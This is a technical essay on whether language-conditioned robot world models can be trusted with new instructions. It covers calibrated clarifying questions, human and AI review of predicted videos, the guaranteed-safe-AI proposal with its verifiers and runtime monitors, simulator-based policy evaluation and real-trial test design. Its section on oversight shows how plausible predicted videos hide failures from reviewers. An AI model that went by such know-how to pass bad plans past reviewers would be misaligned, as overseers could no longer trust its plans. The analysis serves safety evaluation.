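Suppose a developer calibrates the system on its own staff's requests and then sells the robot to families. Some families ask for things the staff never thought of, so the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. Say the correct option stays in the set 90 per cent of the time for familiar kinds of request but only 40 per cent of the time for new kinds, which make up 15 per cent of what families ask. The overall rate is then

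$$0.85 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.40 = 0.825$$

The error rate has risen from the promised 10 per cent to 17.5 per cent, and nothing in the system's output reveals the change.

Adding the new kinds of request to the calibration set in the right proportion restores the guarantee, but only on average across all requests. The system could keep the correct option in 99 per cent of familiar cases and 40 per cent of new ones and still exceed 90 per cent overall. A developer can prevent this by calibrating each kind of request separately, if somebody has anticipated that kind and the system can recognise it.

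Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect calibration cases in the home by having its user say what they meant. The researchers used 400 cases, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks. That much labeling is manageable for one household, but the family would have to repeat it when its requests changed.

What a question can achieve also depends on three assumptions: the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly, the robot can carry out the plan, and the person answers accurately. Cosmos3 Nano's trouble with the mustard bottle shows how the second can fail. A system can interpret a request correctly, and so have no reason to ask, but still not carry it out.

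### An experiment in discussing plans

The other check is for a person to review the plan. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with EMMA-LWM, their world model for MESSENGER. The agent is given a game it has never played and is not allowed to practise. It generates a playthrough with its world model, presents that as a plan, and learns from feedback before it makes a real move.

The feedback comes in two forms. A simulated expert corrects the plan, either by naming the best action at each step or by replacing the whole plan with a better one. The agent also receives a description of the game, which changes the world model's predictions. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment in 90 test games, 30 from each test set, and played each finished policy 48 times in the real game. These are the average scores, out of a possible 1.5, when a near-optimal expert named the best actions:

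| World model | NewCombo | NewAttr | NewAll |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manual | 0.75 | −0.41 | −0.21 |
| Ordinary Transformer | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| EMMA-LWM | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Perfect parser | 1.04 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

On NewAll, the hardest set, the agent lost most games without a manual and did reasonably well with one, as its score rose from −0.21 to 0.62. The 95 per cent intervals are about 0.2 either way, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The agent without a manual had the same expert but still did badly, because it learned good moves for an inaccurate model of the game. In that model, the enemy might stand still or carry the message.

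The quality of the expert also mattered. When a weaker expert replaced whole plans, EMMA-LWM's agent scored 0.13 on NewAll, compared with −0.33 without a manual and 0.49 with the perfect parser. In this version the agent imitates the plans its own world model scores highest, so a misread manual can make it copy the wrong ones.

This is good evidence that a description can improve an agent's plans before it acts, but much weaker evidence that human review would do so, because no person took part. The language feedback was the game's own manual, supplied once and in full regardless of the plan. A real supervisor would have to watch the plan, notice that the agent has mistaken the whale for an enemy, and say so in a sentence that the model interprets correctly. In the experiment, nobody had to notice a mistake, and the manual used the kind of sentences the model had trained on.

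### Mistakes the reviewer can't see

A reviewer can easily spot some mistakes, such as the robot lifting the whole tissue box in 1X's video. But if the model gets the request right and wrongly predicts a firm grip, the video looks fine. A misread manual can be just as hard to detect. If a world model mistakes the enemy for the message, it may predict an easy win, and the plan will look good to anyone who doesn't already know which creature is the enemy.

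A calculation with illustrative figures shows how much this matters. Suppose 20 of every 100 plans are bad, and the model depicts half of those as successes. The reviewer approves these ten because nothing looks wrong. Of the ten that visibly fail, the reviewer catches seven. In total, 13 bad plans get through. With $b$ for the share of bad plans, $s$ for the share of those that the model shows as successes, and $r$ for the share of visible failures that the reviewer catches,

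$$P(\text{bad and approved}) = b\,\big[s + (1-s)(1-r)\big] = 0.2 \times 0.65 = 0.13$$

The reviewer catches only $(1-s)\,r = 35$ per cent of the bad plans. Even a perfect reviewer would catch just half, which would not satisfy $c > \tfrac{1}{2}$ if the bad plans are misunderstandings and there is no other check. Training reviewers can raise $r$, but only a better world model or a source of information other than its video can overcome the limit set by $s$.

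Xu and colleagues provide an estimate of $s$ from a small test with human raters. They had a world model predict 15 robot movements that had failed in reality, and showed the predicted videos to three people outside the research. By majority vote, the raters judged that 8 of the 15 videos showed a success. After the researchers trained the model on failures, the number fell to 0 of 15. That is encouraging, but with so few cases the true rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent. All the movements came from one robot doing one task, picking up a cup and placing it.

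Generated videos can also hide failures. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the text given to Wan 2.2 described a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a successful lift with no visual defects. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which the predicted fingers only touch an object but it rises anyway. An attentive reviewer might notice this, but almost none of the videos that looked successful to Zhao and colleagues' raters worked when executed.

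Sometimes the outcome depends on a detail that the model ignores. *The Flip Test* (2026) gave 11 video models pairs of starting images that should lead to different outcomes. In one simulated pair, a ball drops through a pipe in one case but not in the other. Seven models showed it dropping through in both, and only two got both outcomes right. On simulated tasks, the highest average was 13.3 per cent of pairs predicted correctly. The models did better on real scenes, where averages ranged from 4.5 to 52.7 per cent. A reviewer would have to look at the real pipe, not just the prediction, to discover the problem.

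### AI reviewers and combined checks

Replacing the person with an AI reviewer saves time but doesn't solve this. In *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged from 12 frames whether a robot had completed its task. It was right for 81.6 per cent of 256 real clips, but for 64.5 per cent of the videos predicted by one world model and 66.4 per cent of those predicted by another. If GPT-5.4 misreads predicted videos as often as real ones, the world models showed the correct outcome about three-quarters of the time.

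AI reviewers can also be too generous. In Li, Wang and colleagues' study, people gave Cosmos 14B's videos of false or impossible requests an average realism score of 0.35, while GPT-5.4 gave them 0.77. The comparison is rough because GPT-5.4 rated the full benchmark and the people rated a sample. Their ratings agreed better on whether the task was complete. *RoboGaze* (2026) describes a system that lists visible faults in robot videos, and warns that an empty list does not mean a robot could perform the movement.

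Using both questions and video review should catch more misunderstandings than using either alone. If questions catch 50 per cent and review catches 35 per cent, together they catch 67.5 per cent when their misses are independent, but only 50 per cent when review catches nothing that questions miss. Such complete overlap is a real danger when one model supplies both the confidence score and the video, because the same misreading can produce high confidence and a convincing video of success. A reviewer therefore needs independent information, such as a second camera view of the real scene or a separate system's statement of what the request means.

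### The proposal to prove that plans are safe

Zhang and colleagues present their experiment as being in the spirit of guaranteed safe AI, a much more ambitious idea. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to replace the reviewer's judgement with a proof. Their proposal has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
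- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example that a robot never holds boiling water over a person.
- The verifier checks the system against the specification and produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of a violation.

The proof applies only to the world as the model describes it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model is wrong with probability at most $p$ at each step, a plan proved safe for $H$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-p)^H$. As with error-free rollouts, a 1 per cent error rate per step reduces this guaranteed probability to 72 per cent after 32 steps. Raising it to 99 per cent requires an error rate of about 0.03 per cent per step.

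They therefore require far more of a world model than current systems can provide. The model should cover every future effect that matters for safety, represent its own uncertainty, and ideally be understandable to the people who rely on it. They rank approaches from level 0, which has no world model, to level 5, which needs none because the safety property holds in every possible world. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, which fairly describes EMMA-LWM and the video models. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model, and level 4 requires a proof that it is consistent with the laws of physics.

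The main objection is that nobody can build such a model for the messy situations where people want to use AI. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. He adds that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough models and measurements of the starting conditions. For example, a household robot would need to know how slippery a cup is and whether a child in the doorway is about to run.

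Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be reliable without being exact if it predicts a range of outcomes that always includes the real one. For a robot carrying a cup, the model might allow for the cup slipping at any moment. The verifier would then approve only routes on which a dropped cup would not land on anyone. This would remove the reviewer's main difficulty, because the model would no longer predict only success when failure was also possible. Ammann adds that a monitor can compare the predictions with what happens and switch to a safer backup system if they diverge.

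Dalrymple and colleagues add that any safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is fair, but an explicit assumption can still be false. They also argue that if an AI system is capable enough to carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weak for household robots, which can scald someone without being able to carry out complicated plans.

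The reply about ranges is the most promising, but the ranges must be narrow enough to be useful. If the model allows for the cup slipping, the arm jerking and the child being anywhere, the verifier may reject every plan. One commenter on Ammann's post, who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape, calls the claim that such useful ranges are feasible "risible" and asks for a demonstration.

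Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. The same difficulty would arise in specifying that a robot must do what its owner meant. A verifier could enforce a rule about boiling water even if the robot misread the request, because the rule applies whatever the owner said. But putting the mustard bottle on the wrong side of the raisin box breaks no safety rule, so the verifier would approve that plan.

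## Using a world model as the test environment

Developers also use world models to test robot policies. Real trials are slow because somebody has to reset the scene and supervise every attempt. Distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 attempts per policy, according to *Physical AI*. A video world model can run thousands of attempts without a robot. For new instructions, the question is whether a policy that follows them in generated video would also follow them in a real kitchen.

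### How a simulated test works

Suppose a developer wants to test the instruction "put the glove in the box". The policy receives the instruction and a real image of the table, and outputs about a second of movement. The world model takes the image and the movement and generates the camera images that should follow. The policy then receives the last of these images with the same instruction, and the cycle repeats. At the end, somebody watches the video and judges whether the glove is in the box.

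Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Ctrl-World*, write one round of this loop as

$$A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, \ell) \qquad \text{and then} \qquad o_{t+1},\dots,o_{t+H} \sim W(\cdot \mid o_t, A_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $W$ is the world model and $A_t$ is a sequence of $H$ actions. The instruction $\ell$ goes only to the policy. Ctrl-World is therefore not language-conditioned when used this way, and a misreading can come only from the policy or from whoever scores the video. A simulator that also takes text, such as one that reads a manual, could misread it too.

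### Gemini Robotics policies in a Veo simulator

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) compared this kind of test with more than 1,600 real trials. The team fine-tuned Google's Veo 2 video generator on robot data to predict four camera views from the current images and a planned sequence of robot poses. They used it to test eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot.

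Under ordinary conditions, the team ran each of the eight policies on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the simulator and on real robots. People scored the generated eight-second episodes. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were lower.

The 80 combinations included reworded instructions, some in Spanish, some made more specific or less specific, and some with typos, such as "put the brwn bar into the top pckt of the lnch bag". The team reports one overall result, so the correlation doesn't show whether the simulator can predict failures caused by unfamiliar wording.

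To create out-of-distribution conditions, the team used an AI image editor to change the opening scene, then recreated the edited scenes with real props. They changed the background, added a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or added a new object for the robot to handle. The instruction changed only when they added a new object to handle, for example from putting a banana in a bowl to putting a pink brush in it.

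For the strongest policy, the simulator predicted that a new object would lower success the most and distractions the least, and real trials showed the same pattern. Predicted and real success had a correlation of 0.86 across conditions, but this was calculated from only four or five data points, one per condition, so a 95 per cent interval would include zero.

The simulator also compared policies well when the background changed or there were distractions. Comparing them on new objects, the condition most relevant to new instructions, was harder because all the policies did badly. The videos still helped diagnose failures. When told to handle the pink brush, the policy often went for a more familiar object such as the banana, an example of the scene prior. A simulator can reveal this mistake without predicting contact accurately, because the arm heads for the wrong object before touching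 anything.

### Good rankings with wrong success rates

Predicted success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains that the Pearson correlation measures how closely predicted and real rates follow a straight line. If three policies really succeed 80, 60 and 40 per cent of the time and the simulator predicts 40, 30 and 20 per cent, the correlation is a perfect 1.

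The Gemini Robotics Team also used a measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{simulator orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}]$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. For each policy, the formula finds the largest real gap between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps. In the example above the result is zero, the best possible score, even though every predicted rate is half the real one. (The team's figure for the four kinds of change was 0.06.)

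The success rates predicted by a world model can be far from the real ones. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) tested four policies on opening and closing drawers in five world models. The average gap between predicted and real success rates ranged from 15.1 to 42.1 percentage points, depending on the world model.

Guo and colleagues' results show where some of this error comes from. They ran three policies on seven tasks, such as folding a towel and closing a laptop, and scored two things separately: whether the robot attempted the right task, and whether it completed it. These are the averages over the seven tasks:

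| Policy | Followed instruction, real | Followed instruction, simulated | Succeeded, real | Succeeded, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 37% | 25% | 34% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 52% | 42% | 48% | 29% |
| π0.5 | 82% | 69% | 76% | 49% |

Ctrl-World ranked the policies correctly on both measures but understated both, success more so. For example, π0.5 closed the real laptop 70 per cent of the time but the simulated one only 5 per cent of the time. Guo and colleagues attribute such gaps to imprecise predictions of collisions, sliding and rotation. Policies also tend to retry after failing on a real robot, and the world model sometimes fails to reproduce this behaviour.

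### Generated practice for new instructions

Ctrl-World can also help a policy learn instructions it handles badly. Guo and colleagues had π0.5 attempt tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, such as picking up the larger of two red blocks or folding a towel from left to right. To get varied attempts, they changed the arm's starting position or had a language model reword the instruction, for example from "place glove in box" to "pick up the cloth and put it inside the box".

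They generated 400 attempts per task, and people picked out 25 to 50 that succeeded. After π0.5 was trained on these, its average success rate on the tasks rose from 38.7 to 83.4 per cent. On the two unfamiliar objects, a glove and a stapler, it rose from 25 to 75 per cent.

This is a large gain from generated data, but human selection was essential. The people who chose the successful videos understood the instruction and linked its words to the right outcome. The final test also used the kinds of task the policy had just practised, so it doesn't show how the policy would handle another unfamiliar instruction.

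### The right success rate for the wrong reasons

A simulator can get a policy's success rate exactly right while misrepresenting how it fails. Consider two policies with these illustrative results from 100 attempts each:

| | Succeeds | Goes for the wrong object | Drops the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, real | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| Policy A, simulated | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| Policy B, real | 50 | 10 | 40 |
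| Policy B, simulated | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The simulator's success rates match the real ones, and it ranks the policies correctly. But a developer who relied on it would try to improve policy A's grip, when the policy's main problem is choosing the object. The simulator also shows only a fifth of policy A's misunderstandings, so it would be a poor test of whether the policy meets the second condition for trust, that most misunderstandings are found before they do harm.

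Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested whether this happens in practice. They ran the same policies in a reference environment and in seven world models, starting from the same images and robot positions. The reference was a physics simulator for LIBERO and RoboTwin, and a real humanoid robot for two other tasks. Experts then classified each failure as a planning error, such as choosing the wrong object, or an execution error, such as dropping the right one. With $f(c)$ for the share of all attempts that end in failure type $c$, the error for one policy on one task is

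$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} \left| f_{\text{reference}}(c) - f_{\text{model}}(c) \right|$$

In the example above, the error is 20 percentage points for policy A and 30 for policy B. On RoboTwin, the seven world models' average errors ranged from 15.9 to 33.5 points. Rerunning the policies in RoboTwin itself also changed the results by chance, but only by 6.1 points on average.

The models also showed policies failing at the wrong stages of a task. DW05 was the best at predicting which policies succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.597, but its correlation for the stages at which they fail was only 0.052. Rerunning the policies in RoboTwin gave 0.942 and 0.903 for the same two correlations. When one policy had to arrange blocks by size, 66 per cent of its attempts in RoboTwin failed while grasping the small block. In DreamDojo, 6 per cent failed at that stage, and most failures happened later,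 when the robot placed a block.

Ctrl-World ranked Guo and colleagues' three policies correctly, but its success-rate correlation on RoboTwin was only 0.173. The RoboTwin test, by Zhang, Tang and colleagues, differed in that it compared policies task by task, used a different robot and gave the policies a single camera view. A simulator's good results in one setting are therefore weak evidence that it will do well in another.

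### Where success turns into failure

A small change in a scene can make a reliable policy fail. To see whether world models predict this, Zhang, Tang and colleagues chose 60 pairs of nearby RoboTwin conditions between which a policy's success rate changed sharply. In one case, turning a bottle from −60 to −80 degrees lowered the success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Of the seven world models tested, four predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

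The world model understated the size of the change in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2 per cent). The researchers chose sharp changes, and a model with random errors would also understate most of those, so this figure doesn't show that these models understate changes in general. Still, they missed most of the sharp changes, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

The errors in failure types were smaller on the real humanoid, averaging 9.2 to 23.6 points across six world models, but the researchers didn't test sharp changes there.

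None of these comparisons tests new instructions. Zhang, Tang and colleagues used the same instruction in the reference and generated runs, and for RoboTwin they used the benchmark's "seen" instructions. The errors therefore occurred with familiar wording. The study doesn't show whether the models become less accurate when a new instruction leads a policy to do something unusual.

### Why a simulator cannot certify itself

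Suppose a manual describes a mage that flees, but the simulator has it chase. A policy that makes the same mistake will do well in the simulated game, and one that reads the manual correctly may do badly, because the test measures agreement with the simulator rather than with the person who wrote the manual. If the policy and the simulator learned from the same data, they may well share the mistake.

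Running more simulated attempts can't correct a bias in the simulator. With 10,000 attempts, the margin of error is about 1 percentage point, but if the simulator's success rate is 20 points too high, the estimate will still be about 20 points too high.

A simulator that receives only movements can't misinterpret the instruction, but it may still predict success too often. Xu and colleagues adapted Ctrl-World to a new scene using successful demonstrations of a robot placing a cup. They gave it 71 altered movements that had failed on the real robot, and 65 of the predictions looked more like success than failure. The automatic measure they used counts more predictions as successes than human raters do. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with Guo and colleagues' finding that Ctrl-World understated success. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the task, the movements and the training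 data, so a developer can't correct it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

A larger simulator may not help either. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the original 14-billion-parameter DreamDojo correctly predicted only 12.8 per cent of failures, about a quarter of the 2-billion-parameter version's rate.

Scoring can introduce the same circularity. People who understood the instructions judged the videos in both the Veo and Ctrl-World studies, but both teams suggest that AI models could take over this work. If an AI judge misreads a request the same way the policy does, it will count the wrong result as a success.

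Developers can rely on a simulator more when they use it to look for failures, because they can check each one in reality. The Gemini Robotics Team generated a scene with a person's hand near a red block and told the robot, "Quick, grab the red block!" In the video, the gripper touched the hand. The team recreated the scene with props and observed the same unsafe behaviour, which confirmed that the fault was real. A simulated run without any contact would not have shown that the robot's policy was safe.

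Few benchmarks provide the outside evidence that certification would need. Jena and colleagues' survey lists only four that turn predictions into executed actions. Another 113 run a policy in an environment and score the result, and 43 score predictions without acting on them.

### Correcting the simulator with real trials

A developer doesn't have to trust the simulator if a modest number of real trials can measure its bias. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for doing this. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies it to robots.

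The developer runs $N$ cases only in the simulator, with results $f_j$, and another $n$ cases both in the simulator and in reality. For these paired cases, $f_i$ is the simulated result and $Y_i$ the real one. The estimated real success rate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)$$

The second term corrects the simulated success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 simulated household requests. In 50 paired cases, it succeeds 41 times in the simulator and 30 times in reality. The correction is $(30-41)/50 = -0.22$, so the estimated real success rate is 58 per cent.

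The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is badly wrong, because its expected bias appears in both terms and cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}[f] + \mathbb{E}[Y - f] = \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

This works only if both sets of cases are random samples from the same deployment population. Then, if the simulator misinterprets new instructions, the same errors will appear in the paired cases, where the real results reveal them.

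A poor simulator doesn't make the estimate biased, but it does make the simulated runs useless. When $N$ is very large, the variance of the estimate is about $\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)/n$, compared with $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$ for real trials alone. If real and simulated results vary equally and have correlation $\rho$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y-f) = 2(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

so the simulator helps only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. This is the correlation between individual paired trials. A simulator can rank whole policies well and still be poor at predicting which attempts will succeed, so the correlations in the Veo study don't settle whether this method would save real trials.

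Badithela and colleagues used a physics simulator, not a video world model. In one experiment, they trained the π0 policy to put seven kinds of object into a box and tested it on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They drew 60 paired trials and ran over 2,100 additional simulations. The correlation between paired results was 0.59, and the method needed about 20 per cent fewer real trials for the same precision.

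Excluding the hardest starting position reduced the correlation to about −0.05, and the simulator then provided no benefit. For another policy, trained on a single task, the correlation was 0.72 and the simulator reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25 per cent. The 90 per cent interval was still 16 percentage points wide, compared with 18.7 points using real trials alone.

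Those savings are useful but modest. The experiment also met the sampling condition only approximately, because the additional simulated objects came from a separate digital library. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same method with simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones. Badithela and colleagues suggest measuring how well video world models predict paired real trials, to see whether these models could replace the physics simulator.

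The same formula can estimate how often a policy misunderstands people. The developer would set $Y_i$ to 1 if the real robot pursued something other than what the person meant, and $f_i$ to 1 if the simulated robot did. On average across the population, this would correct the kind of error that Zhang, Tang and colleagues found.

An average can still hide poor performance on new instructions. If new concepts and tasks make up 10 per cent of a household's requests, a random sample of 60 paired trials will include about six of them. That is far too few to estimate how often such requests fail, so the developer would have to run more real trials of them.

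A developer also can't correct for cases that never appear in the real data. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) makes this point about related methods for removing bias, which can compensate for rare actions but not absent ones. It adds that retraining a video generator on its own output provides no new evidence. If none of the real trials involves opening a jar, the developer can't tell from the corrected average whether the robot can open one.

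## A test that could justify trust

A simulator can't be used to verify its own accuracy, so developers need well-chosen real trials to justify trust in a robot. Suppose a company wants to sell a household robot that hears a spoken request, predicts what will happen and acts. The company would like to tell buyers that the robot rarely does something they didn't mean. Most of the pieces of a test for that claim already exist in separate studies.

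### Who and what the claim covers

The company first writes down its deployment population. Here, that is English-speaking adults in their first three months with the robot, who ask it to fetch, put away or wipe things in a kitchen or living room, with nobody reviewing the predicted videos. The company excludes requests involving knives, medicines or hot liquids. It sets the three-month limit because owners learn over time which phrases work. An exclusion is valid only if the robot enforces it. If the robot fetches a cup when a child asks for one, children belong to the population even if the company says the robot is only for adults.

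Because the requests are spoken, hearing "jug" for "mug" counts as a failure, even if every later step works. The company sets one limit for failures such as a cup on the wrong shelf and another for damage such as a broken cup or a hurt person. In this example, it allows failures on 2 per cent of requests and damage on 0.1 per cent, and it wants 90 per cent of misunderstandings to be detected before they do harm.

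The test has to fix these limits before the first trial. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, recommend setting them for each critical scenario, along with a minimum number of trials. In their hypothetical example, 100,000 daytime runs down an empty corridor don't test whether a hospital robot can cope with a wet floor at night in a crowded corridor with a wheelchair user.

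### Requests from people with a chore to do

*Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) audited several widely used robot datasets and found that many rely on repetitive instructions. If a company asked its own staff for test sentences, those could easily be repetitive too.

The company could instead recruit 1,000 households that didn't contribute to the training data and have never seen the robot. At random moments during a week, an app asks someone in each home to say aloud a chore they want done right then. The app also photographs the room and records what the person meant. The company collects all of this before anyone knows what the robot will do. Running each request in the home where it arose would be best. Rebuilding the scenes in a test flat would be cheaper but would miss whatever the photographs leave out.

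Two people then sort the requests into familiar ones and the five kinds of new instruction. They need access to the training data because whether an instruction is new depends on what the model was trained on. They also label descriptions, such as "That ring's still hot," which doesn't ask for anything but should change what a language-conditioned world model predicts for a cloth placed on that ring.

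### Several instructions for each scene

One success may only be the robot's habit in that scene. The tester therefore resets the room and gives the robot other instructions from the same starting position. Suppose a mug and a bowl are on the table:

- "Stick the mug up top" is the original request.
- "Could you put that mug on the top shelf?" has the same meaning and comes from somebody else.
- "Put the bowl on the top shelf" is a counterfactual instruction.

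Descriptions should be tested the same way. If the tester tells a robot wiping the hob that the left ring is hot in one run and that the right ring is hot in the next, the robot should avoid the ring it was told is hot each time. Few existing tests do anything similar. Jena and colleagues describe counterfactual ability as almost entirely unmeasured in the 160 benchmarks they surveyed.

Somebody also has to check that the robot can physically do what the instruction asks. Before collecting any results from the models, Abbas and colleagues had a scripted controller attempt each placement, and they dropped a planned scene that it couldn't solve. In a home, a person could do this check by operating the arm remotely.

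The scoring rule needs similar care. For a request to park in a named space, You et al. require the car's outline to lie inside that space, at a valid heading and a low enough speed, for a set time. The household version might require the right mug to be upright on the top shelf ten seconds after the gripper lets go, with the bowl still on the table. Without the last condition, a robot could pass the test by moving everything.

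The extra wordings show whether the robot follows the words, but they don't add independent evidence about how often it fails, because four runs in one kitchen with one mug share most of their difficulties. Only the original requests should count towards the failure rate.

### Finding the step that failed

For every trial, the company saves the transcript, the system's statement of what it will do, the predicted video, the movements and the final scene. These records help locate a failure, but a correct statement doesn't prove that the rest of the system used that statement, as the mustard bottle example with Cosmos3 Nano shows. A better method is to repeat the failed trial with one stage replaced by a correct version.

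| What the tester supplies | Likely fault if the robot now succeeds |
|---|---|
| The same request in a phrase from the training data | Wording |
| A mark on the intended object in the camera image | Grounding |
| A recording of the task in place of the generated video | Prediction |

If none of these replacements helps, the fault is probably in control. The tester also has to repeat the unchanged trial several times, because some failures disappear by chance. The last replacement, inserting a recording, suits a robot with a separate video model, but a world-action model that generates video and movement together may have no place to insert one.

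The company should also compare each prediction with what happened. It should count the cases where the model predicted success but the robot failed, because a person reviewing the predicted video would have had no reason to object.

### Requests that call for a question or a refusal

A robot told "Bring me the cup" should ask which one if there are two cups on the table, but not if there is only one. The company tests such requests in pairs, one unclear and one clear, so that a robot can't pass by always asking. Other pairs might include a cup that isn't there, a shelf beyond the robot's reach, or a dry floor that somebody describes as slippery. The company must decide in advance how many needless questions it will tolerate, perhaps one in 20 clear requests.

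You et al. include six driving cases in which obeying the passenger literally would be unsafe or impossible, so the car should refuse, do something safe instead or follow only part of the request. Their models choose actions and are not tested as world models, so the cases are a precedent only by analogy. Six cases can expose a fault but are far too few to rule one out. A system that handled all six correctly could still fail on up to 39 per cent of such requests, at 95 per cent confidence.

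### How many trials the claim needs

That figure comes from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is $\varepsilon$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials, all without failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
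|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a study. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such studies, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The same question applies to robot tests, because if nobody checks which mug is on the shelf, putting the wrong one there counts as a success.

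Each failure increases the number of trials needed. With one failure the bound is about 4.7 divided by $n$, and with two it is about 6.3 divided by $n$. A company that saw two broken cups would need about 6,300 trials to support its limit of 0.1 per cent.

These numbers are large but achievable. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared robot models in pairs at 124 sites, including offices, food courts, factories and homes. Up to 30 full-time operators made 5,699 comparisons, or more than 11,000 robot runs, in about six weeks. The robots' performance was a bigger problem than the number of runs, since every system struggled to complete open-world tasks reliably. The models also ranked quite differently on different robots, so the company has to test the machine it plans to sell.

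The limit on undetected misunderstandings is harder to test because the company must first collect some misunderstandings. To show that the robot or its owner notices at least 90 per cent of them in time, the company needs to see 29 caught in a row. If the true rate were below 90 per cent, the chance of such a run would be less than 5 per cent, since $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$. If the robot misunderstands one request in 50, collecting 29 misunderstandings takes about 1,450 requests, and a robot that misunderstands less often would need even more. The company could speed this up by using phrases it knows the robot misreads, but the resulting catch rate would apply only to similar misunderstandings.

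### Why 3,000 requests may be worth fewer

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and requests from one person are not independent. Someone who calls every cup a "beaker" may defeat the robot again and again. The usual correction is the design effect, as given in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. With $m$ requests per person and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results for one person,

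$$\mathrm{DE} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathrm{DE}}$$

where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent trials that the sample is worth. Suppose 100 people give 30 requests each and the correlation is 0.1. The design effect is 3.9, so the 3,000 requests are worth about 770 independent ones. If the robot never fails, the bound is near 0.4 per cent instead of 0.1.

| People | Requests each | Worth in independent trials | Bound with no failures |
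|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 769 | 0.39% |
| 300 | 10 | 1,579 | 0.19% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2,500 | 0.12% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |

Asking the same 100 people for more requests hardly helps, because at this correlation their requests can never provide more information than 1,000 independent trials, however many they make. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* likewise advises that in teaching trials the number of groups usually matters more than the number of people in each.

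The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. In education research most values lie between 0 and 0.2, and at 0.2 the bound for 100 people rises to about 0.7 per cent. The company can't estimate the correlation from a flawless test, because every result is the same, so it would need a pilot study with some failures. The design effect is only approximate when there are no failures, because statisticians derived it for averages. Two simple models of how failures might cluster give bounds of roughly 0.2 and 0.3 per cent with the same correlation.

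*Physical AI* points out that trials may share a setup, an operator or a long continuous run, so results can cluster by these as well as by person. *LEAF* (2026) tests whether AI agents controlling robots can correct their own failures. It used 40 tasks with three versions of each, and its statistical comparisons between models treat the task as the unit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 50.0 per cent of first attempts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 47.5 per cent, not a significant difference.

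### A result for each kind of instruction

The company should publish the share, number of trials and failure rate for each kind of instruction, because the overall failure rate depends on the mix. If new concepts and tasks make up 10 per cent of requests, a random sample of 3,000 would include about 300 of them. If none of those fail, the upper bound on the failure rate for that kind is 1 per cent, ten times the overall bound. The company can collect extra requests of the rarer kinds, as long as it weights each kind by its true share when it calculates the overall rate.

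If a test gives five separate 95 per cent bounds, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 25 per cent. Using 99 per cent bounds limits this chance to 5 per cent. With no failures in $n$ trials, each of these bounds is about $4.6/n$.

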